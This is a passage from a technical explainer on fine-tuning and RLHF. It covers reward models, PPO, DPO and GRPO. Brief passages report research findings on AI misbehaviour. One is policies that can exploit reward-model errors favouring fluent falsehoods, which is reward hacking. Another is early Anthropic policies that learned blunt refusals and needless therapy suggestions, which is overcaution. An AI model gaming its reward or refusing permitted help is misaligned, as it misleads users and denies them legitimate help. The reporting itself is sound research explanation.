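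Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In smaller experiments, filtering the training answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind brought little improvement.

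The researchers used this to argue for what they call the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use when interacting with users.

The headline numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. The percentages count ties in LIMA's favor, and the researchers and their colleagues wrote most of the test prompts and some of the training examples. More importantly, people's preferences between chat answers may reflect style more than ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task, such as grade-school mathematics. The specialized models did far better at their tasks. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using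 LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred those from the LIMA-style model, which often got the problems wrong.

Rufus-Air takes the opposite approach. Amazon fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. It commissioned no new human writing, and other language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models, generated many of the answers.

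| Kind of example | Examples | Share of examples | Share of tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | 3.57 million | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| General chat | 1.60 million | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Science and engineering | 1.36 million | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Mathematics | 1.15 million | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| Code | 0.79 million | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Coding with tools | 0.55 million | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The two shares differ because worked mathematics and long coding sessions take many more tokens than a chat reply. After masking, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens count toward the loss. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens.

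Chang and colleagues write that SFT builds abilities and is "not merely a warm-up" for reinforcement learning. They compare their model after SFT alone with the official GLM-4.5-Air, which started from the same base model and also went through reinforcement learning. The SFT model scored higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (57.8 against 33.6), and on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (90.8 against 84.2). It scored lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (68.2 against 73.9).

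These results show that SFT can improve a model substantially, but not that it needs 9 million examples. Chang and colleagues report no run on a smaller sample, and the early plateau in their test scores suggests that much of the benefit came well before the end of training. Their claim also depends on the source of the answers, because DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, and a model that imitates its solutions partly inherits the results of that training.

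Much of the disagreement comes from different goals for the model. According to Lambert, small, focused datasets can work well if the model only needs to chat and doesn't need harder skills such as mathematics and code. For a model that will go through the full range of later training, he estimates that about a million prompts are useful, after which returns diminish quickly. Datasets of about 10,000 human-written examples were among the best available soon after ChatGPT's release, but large sets of model-generated answers now work better on most tasks.

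### What imitation leaves out

Each demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer but not how good the alternatives are, and collecting more demonstrations does not change this. In the example about France, the loss on the first token depends only on the probability of "Paris". Moving probability to "Paris" from "Lyon", which is wrong, reduces the loss exactly as much as moving the same amount from "The", which could begin "The capital is Paris".

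Reinforcement learning provides such a signal by scoring the model's own answers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, but InstructGPT had also learned from tens of thousands of additional prompts and comparisons of answers to them. The result therefore cannot separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the training method.

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same data. They trained three base models with each method, using 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, Tulu and Infinity. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. A separate embedding model turned each answer and the demonstration into vectors, lists of numbers representing their meaning. The reward was the cosine similarity between the answer's vector and the demonstration's, which is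 highest when the two point in the same direction. The researchers also tried SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

The table gives their results on the Tulu data with the smaller of two embedding models. AlpacaEval is the length-corrected percentage of answers that a model judge prefers to a reference model's. IFEval is the percentage of prompts whose checkable instructions, such as a word limit, the model follows.

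| Base model | AlpacaEval: SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | IFEval: SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 58.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 68.2 | 60.3 | 75.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone won on AlpacaEval with all three models but lost on IFEval, where Llama scored 20.6, barely above its 18.0 before any fine-tuning. A reward for similar meaning probably gives little information about whether an answer has the right number of words, and a base model that rarely follows such instructions gives reinforcement learning few good attempts to build on. Chang and colleagues cite this shortage of good attempts as a reason for putting a strong SFT stage first.

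Results on the Infinity data were less consistent. On AlpacaEval, reinforcement learning beat SFT with Qwen 7B (26.3% to 21.0%) but lost with Llama (11.2% to 14.9%). Using both raised the scores to 30.7% with Qwen and 24.7% with Llama. The benefit of combining the methods is the most dependable finding, although the combination also used the most computation. The comparison between the two single methods is not perfectly even either, because generating and scoring eight answers per prompt takes more computation than SFT, and the researchers used different software for each method.

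The experiment suggests that a model can learn more from the same demonstrations by training on its own answers. But the demonstration is still the ideal in the reward, so a better answer can receive a lower reward than a close paraphrase of the demonstration.

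## One reward model for many kinds of task

A labeler can prefer an answer that nobody demonstrated, so comparisons do not tie a model to one ideal answer. To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a formula that links an answer's score to the chance that a labeler will prefer it.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Suppose answers A and B to the same prompt have scores *a* and *b*. The model treats eᵃ and eᵇ as the answers' strengths, and the probability that a labeler prefers A is A's share of the total:

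*P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)*

Dividing the top and bottom by eᵃ gives an equivalent formula that depends only on the difference between the scores:

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾) = σ(a − b)*

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

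*loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)*

If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 1.0 and the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses A and 1.31 if the labeler chooses B.

| Gap in A's favor | Predicted chance of A | Loss if the labeler chooses A | Loss if the labeler chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
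| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Widening the gap from 1 to 3 lowers the loss by 0.26 when the labeler chooses A but raises it by 1.74 when the labeler chooses B. The average loss is therefore lowest when the gap matches how often labelers choose A. If 73% of them choose A, the best gap is about 1.0.

A gap therefore measures how reliably labelers pick one answer, which can differ from how much better that answer is. A spelling mistake that everyone notices may produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that half the labelers miss.

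In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used the strength of preferences to train its reward models. Labelers marked how much better the preferred answer was, and the loss subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores. The margin was larger for stronger preferences, so the reward model had to push the scores of clearly different answers further apart. This made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on such pairs. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

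Giving each answer one score also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If labelers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the score gap in each pair is 1.0, so the gap between A and C must be 2.0 and labelers should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores can match all three results.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that such mismatches should be expected when labelers attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. Developers fit the scores anyway, and the resulting compromise can reverse the ranking labelers would give after careful thought. A perfect fit can also mislead, because if labelers always lean toward familiar formats, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that habit exactly, even when it outweighs real differences in quality.

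### Training on rankings

To build InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI replaced a language model's final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single epoch. In a ranking of nine answers to one prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times in that epoch.

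The researchers then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Each prompt now contributed to one update, and a prompt with 36 pairs counted no more than one with 6. The model also processed each answer once instead of once per pair, which saved computation. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably, but further epochs still caused rapid overfitting.

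OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have required much more compute for reinforcement learning. The instability would also have been a problem for PPO's value function, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will earn, because OpenAI started it from a copy of the reward model. In preliminary tests, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably and produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

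A small reward model may contain less knowledge than the policy it scores. Meta started its reward models from versions of its chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. It warned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to give higher scores to invented facts.

### Scores without a shared zero

Labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, so the training data don't determine how a program's score should compare with a poem's. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two poems written for one prompt, and 2 and 1 to two programs written for another. Adding 100 to both program scores leaves the gap between them at 1, so the predicted preference and the loss stay the same.

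*Poolwise* (2026) proves this in general. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged. Depending on the offsets, differences between prompts could account for none of the variation in scores or almost all of it, with the same loss. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its offsets are unlikely to be as large as 100, but the loss doesn't constrain them.

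OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. The shift was the same for every prompt, so it could not correct offsets that differ from prompt to prompt.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate these offsets fairly well. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change which answer is best, and common algorithms compare each reward with an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. The offsets matter more when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of a dataset or to block every answer below a fixed cutoff.

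Ratings of individual answers can set the zero point that comparisons leave undefined. If a reward model also learns to predict ratings, adding 100 to all its scores produces a large error. *Pragma-VL* (2026) combines the two kinds of training for models that handle images as well as text. Its reward model learns to rank answers from comparisons, while ratings anchor its separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

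Ratings work only if annotators mean the same thing by the same number. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2* because they thought it impractical to hold their human and AI annotators to a shared standard for rating single answers.

### Accuracy and its limits

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could predict the choices of labelers whose data they had not trained on. They split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models learned mostly preferences that the whole team shared, although OpenAI had recruited all the labelers to the same standard.

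Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. Whether a reward model could exceed that rate depends on how the labelers' disagreement is spread across pairs. If 84% of labelers would make the majority choice on every pair, two labelers picked at random would agree about 73% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, even a perfect model would be right only about 73% of the time. OpenAI collected only one judgment for most comparisons, so we can't tell from its data which case is closer to the truth.

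Average accuracy also depends on how many pairs in the test are close in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of pairs overall, 80.7% of those where labelers called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% of those where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. *Llama 2* argues that the clear cases matter most for improving the chat model.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Each doubling of model size or dataset size raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The results for individual kinds of data were less regular, and some did not follow a simple trend.

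The researchers also checked the reward models' calibration. When a well-calibrated model predicts a 73% chance that labelers will prefer an answer, they prefer it about 73% of the time. The models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Good calibration is useful for reinforcement learning because a given gain in score then corresponds to a predictable gain in preference, at least for answers like those in the training data.

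Anthropic's final reward model became less accurate as the answers it compared improved. It was right on 74% of held-out helpfulness comparisons from the first batch of data, 70% from the second and 67% from the third, which contained answers from models already trained with RLHF. Good answers are harder to tell apart, tend to have similar scores and were rarer in the training data, so reward models are least reliable for the kind of answer that reinforcement learning is meant to produce.

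Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75%. But it made three worrying errors, in which it confidently preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. The other answer was a fluent explanation of the Electoral College, but it gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The reward model scored the second answer much higher.

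The test was unusually hard because people had written both answers, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models. Still, the error fits what Anthropic knew about its data, which came from crowdworkers who rarely checked facts. A policy trained against such a reward model can learn to exploit mistakes like this one.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Training a reward model on many kinds of task does not by itself make it worse. Bai and colleagues trained some reward models on both conversations and comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's earlier project. The large models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. The researchers had more trouble when the same answer was good by one standard and bad by another.

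They trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons, each containing 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness consistently scores an answer that fully explains how to rob a bank above a refusal, because the full answer is more helpful.

A mixture can work if the reward model learns to recognize the kind of request and apply the appropriate standard. Larger models did this better. Increasing the weight on harmlessness comparisons tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

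The data can still produce a lopsided reward. Because Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful answers, the harmlessness comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A blunt refusal scored very well, and policies learned it more easily than they learned to give useful help. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and proposed asking workers to choose the best answer instead in future.

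Meta instead trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It suggested that a single model might be harder to train because the two goals can conflict, and because the model would have to distinguish dangerous prompts from ordinary ones as well as good answers from bad. The table shows how often each model predicted labelers' choices on Meta's test data. "Clearest" pairs are those in which labelers called one answer significantly better.

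| Reward model | Safety: all pairs | Safety: clearest | Helpfulness: all pairs | Helpfulness: clearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

Each model did best on its own criterion, but neither fell below chance on the other, unlike Anthropic's single-criterion models. This is likely in part because Meta trained each model on some of both kinds of data. The helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on safety comparisons overall, so specialization helped more with helpfulness. These figures do not show how well one model trained on all the data would have done.

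Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer, so Meta chose between the scores from its safety and helpfulness reward models. It used the safety score if the prompt belonged to a set likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. It then rescaled the chosen score to keep training stable and to balance that score against the KL penalty.

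The 0.15 cutoff is an example of comparing scores across prompts. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. An unsafe answer that it missed could therefore still get a high reward for helpfulness if the prompt was not tagged.

### Better data for the same loss

The loss function for reward models has changed little since InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that, on average, none of those trained with a modified loss beat the one trained with the original loss, though they caution that this may not hold for other models. For Skywork-Reward-V2, they kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and worked on the data instead.

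The researchers began with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of comparisons, and language models labeled similar ones using the human judgments as examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on the results, found comparisons where it disagreed with the human labels, and collected more like them. After eight rounds they had about a million. In the second stage, reward models and language models sorted the rest without further human work.

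The experiments suggest that careful human judgment mattered most. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The information and tools available to annotators also made a large difference. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 when they also received notes on what a good answer to the prompt needed, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines, run code and consult language models.

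Adding 12 million comparisons without this checking did not improve on the starting model, but about 290,000 curated ones were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for that earlier model.

It was also less affected by style. On the hardest part of one benchmark, where the worse answer is presented more attractively, it chose the better answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the earlier model.

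### RewardBench 2

Higher scores on the original RewardBench were no longer good evidence of better reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% came from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not been public before, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. In most of the test, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original *RewardBench*.

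The six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. The last part, Ties, includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the correct colors. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might push the policy toward saying "red" instead of "green" more strongly than toward answering correctly.

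The table shows selected results from 2025. LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Pro are language models used as judges, and the other two are Bradley–Terry reward models.

| Model | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
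| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Malik and colleagues' own (70B) | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 |

Precise instructions were the weakest area for all four models, which is a problem because the models are meant to be used to train instruction following. A short program can often check such instructions more reliably. No model scored highest in every column, and the effect of training data varied by area. In Malik and colleagues' own experiments, one preference dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average. For mathematics, the choice of base model mattered far more than the preference data.

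### Reward models that write out their reasoning

An ordinary reward model takes an answer and outputs a number without intermediate steps. A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, usually comparing two answers and explaining which is better. It can work through a calculation or trace a program before producing a judgment. Some versions judge answers against a written rubric.

Evidence is mixed on whether generative or ordinary reward models are more accurate. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail ordinary ones on benchmarks, and Skywork-Reward-V2 beat several generative models. But on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest setting, while the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 80.0%. The Skywork model did better on knowledge questions, and o3-mini got every coding comparison right.

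Finished reward models differ in data and size as well as method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the method. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked answers much more accurately, but most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers used the two models for reinforcement learning.

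The researchers blame the way developers turn a written judgment into a number. A common method uses the probability that the judge assigns to the words "answer A" as A's reward. Once the judge has written out an argument for A, that probability is often close to 1 whether A is slightly or far better, so the reward carries little information about the size of the difference.

Their alternative uses only rankings. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the judge compares them with one another, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of comparisons it wins. The judge can repeat a comparison and take a majority vote. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the method overrides the judgments with the least support until a consistent ranking remains.

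The total number of wins depends only on the number of answers, so every prompt also has the same average reward. This removes the problem of different zero points. The ranking method needs many more calls to a slow judge, but a variant reduces them by comparing each answer with only a few reference answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the ranking method raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3%.

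### From benchmark score to trained policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its performance in use. They first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

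The link was much weaker for PPO. The researchers trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine automatic tests. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar ones, raising the average from 54.1 to about 60. A model trained on the same kind of preference data without a separate reward model scored roughly the same.

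Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much weaker policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different versions of Llama, or when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. PPO depends more than best-of-N sampling on how the reward model scores the policy's own answers, because PPO keeps changing the policy, while best-of-N only selects among answers from a fixed model.

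This complicates the view in *Llama 2* that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. It also makes OpenAI's choice of a 6-billion-parameter reward model look less surprising. That model came from the same GPT-3 family as the policies and was trained on similar customer prompts, so a larger one with a lower loss may have added little. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts, instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

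## Optimizing the model against the reward model

A reward model scores finished answers, but the score does not show which of an answer's several hundred tokens raised or lowered it. Reinforcement learning works around this by trial and error.

### One training step

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO. In each episode, the policy wrote one answer of up to about 1,000 tokens to a randomly chosen customer prompt. The reward model scored the whole answer, and the episode ended without a reply from a user.

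The KL penalty then reduces the score. It depends on how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model:

*net reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ref(y | x)]*

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π and ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that answer. OpenAI set the coefficient β to 0.02. Training aims to maximize the average net reward over all prompts and the policy's own answers. PPO-ptx adds a term for predicting pretraining text, to limit declines in benchmark performance.

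Suppose answer A scores 2.3 and has a log-probability ratio of 50. The penalty is 0.02 × 50 = 1.0, which leaves 1.3. Answer B scores only 2.0 but has a ratio of 30, so its penalty is 0.6, which leaves 1.4. B therefore has the higher total despite its lower score. A log ratio of 50 means the policy gives the whole answer e⁵⁰ times the probability that the reference model does. In a 200-token answer, this only requires each token to be about 28% more probable on average.

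A net reward of 1.4 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so PPO compares the reward with a prediction. A second network, the value function, takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. If the value function predicted 0.9 and the net reward is 1.4, the advantage is 0.5, and training makes the answer's tokens more probable. If it predicted 1.6, the advantage is −0.2, and training makes them less probable. In practice, each token gets its own advantage, because the KL penalty applies to each token and the value function updates its prediction as the answer grows.

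PPO also limits how much it changes the policy in response to one batch of answers. For each token, it calculates the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Training then tries to increase this quantity:

*min [ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage]*

The clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the quantity, but raising it further does not, so the token stops affecting the policy update. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the quantity only until it reaches 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. If the token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped ratio applies, so raising its probability still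 increases the quantity.

InstructGPT's policy generated answers in batches of 512. The researchers split each batch into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy after each group, so by the last update it differed slightly from the model that had generated the answers. Clipping keeps this difference small, while the KL penalty limits drift from the reference model over the whole run.

The run lasted 256,000 episodes, or 500 batches. There were about 31,000 prompts, so the policy wrote a new answer to each one roughly eight times.

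Researchers had not settled how strong the penalty should be. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, one-twentieth of OpenAI's. The KL divergence, the average log ratio over the policy's own answers, was typically below 100 in their runs, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1. They suspected they could have left it out.

### The optimal policy

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β:

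*best(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) / β] / Z(x)*

Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 0.02:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Multiplier relative to A | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.02 | 2.7 | 0.38 |
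| C | 0.10 | 2.04 | 7.4 | 0.34 |

A reward difference of 0.02 changes the relative odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and a difference of 0.3 changes them by a factor of more than three million. OpenAI's coefficient was therefore a weak restraint in theory, although 500 batches of training are unlikely to bring a policy close to this optimum.

Under the optimal policy, every answer to a prompt has the same net reward. In the earlier example, A's net reward was 1.3 and B's was 1.4, so that policy was not optimal. A's reward was 0.3 higher than B's, so its log ratio should have been 0.3 / 0.02 = 15 higher. It was 20 higher, which means the policy had raised A's probability too far relative to B's.

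Developers cannot calculate the best policy directly from the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. PPO instead uses samples to approach that policy.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the formula without calculating Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

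*r(x, y) = β log [best(y | x) / ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)*

Read this way, any policy implies a reward, namely the one for which that policy would be optimal. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

*loss = −log σ(β log [π(preferred) / ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / ref(rejected)])*

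Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log ratios are 0, the predicted chance that the labeler chose the preferred answer is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred answer's log ratio to 3 and lowers the rejected answer's to −4. The difference between the log ratios is 7, which multiplied by β gives 0.7. The predicted chance rises to 67%, and the loss falls to 0.40.

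Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on comparisons much as supervised fine-tuning trains on demonstrations. It needs no separate reward model or value function, and it avoids the usually slow step of generating answers from the policy during training. In tests on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. DPO remains in use. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centered models, reports DPO training on more than 200,000 pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following.

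DPO and PPO share an objective, but they can reach different policies when the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three answers. Labelers preferred A to B and never saw C, which has zero probability under the reference model. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, however the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy that outputs A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the DPO loss. PPO could not converge to this policy, because the KL penalty for outputting C would be infinite.

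Real models do not assign probabilities of exactly zero, but a small simulation showed a milder form of the problem. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from its data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model in the simulation also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy writes.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

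A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to each request and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged but takes n times as much compute per request. Rejection sampling, as a training method, moves the extra compute into training. The developer generates several answers to each training prompt, keeps the best ones and fine-tunes the language model on them as if they were demonstrations.

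Both methods can choose only among answers that the model already writes. Bai and colleagues cite a formula from the earlier summarization project in which picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of about log n. That is 2.8 for 16 answers, and reaching 10 would take about 22,000 answers per prompt. PPO can move further from the original model with less sampling because it draws each batch from an already improved policy.

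A better reward model can also help best-of-n more than it helps PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same data. Best-of-n improved a fine-tuned model's average benchmark score by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger. With PPO, the average was 62.2 with the smaller reward model and only 62.8 with the larger. This agrees with the weak link that Malik and colleagues later found between reward-model accuracy and PPO results.

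### Comparing answers within a group

PPO's value function is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model scores only the finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced it with an average. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others':

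*advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation*

If four answers score 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, the average is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.29. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.37, −0.34, 0.34 and 1.37. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

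Subtracting the group average suits a reward model trained on comparisons, whose scores can have a different arbitrary offset for each prompt. The offset raises every answer's score and the group average equally, so it cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't affect the optimal policy either, because it also cancels out in Z(x). In PPO, however, the value function has to learn each prompt's offset. If it predicts 1 point too low for a prompt with generally high scores, a below-average answer can seem better than expected, and training will reinforce it.

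Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores. If the four scores are 1.89, 1.90, 1.90 and 1.91, the best and worst answers get advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, although the difference between them may be noise.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the size of the differences in reward and keep only the ranking. They give the best answer in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. They argue that reward models are better at ranking answers than at measuring how much better one is than another. In tests on summarization and chat with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the method reached GRPO's final reward in fewer steps, and a model judge preferred its answers at most stages of training.

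Some of that speed may come from larger updates. The researchers calculate that with groups of eight, the random part of each update has a mean squared size about 1.7 times that under GRPO. They also note that the policy moves away from the reference model faster.

DeepSeek first used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it for a general-purpose model. GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling. According to Lambert, developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the answers it is compared with. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

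### PPO and DPO on the same data

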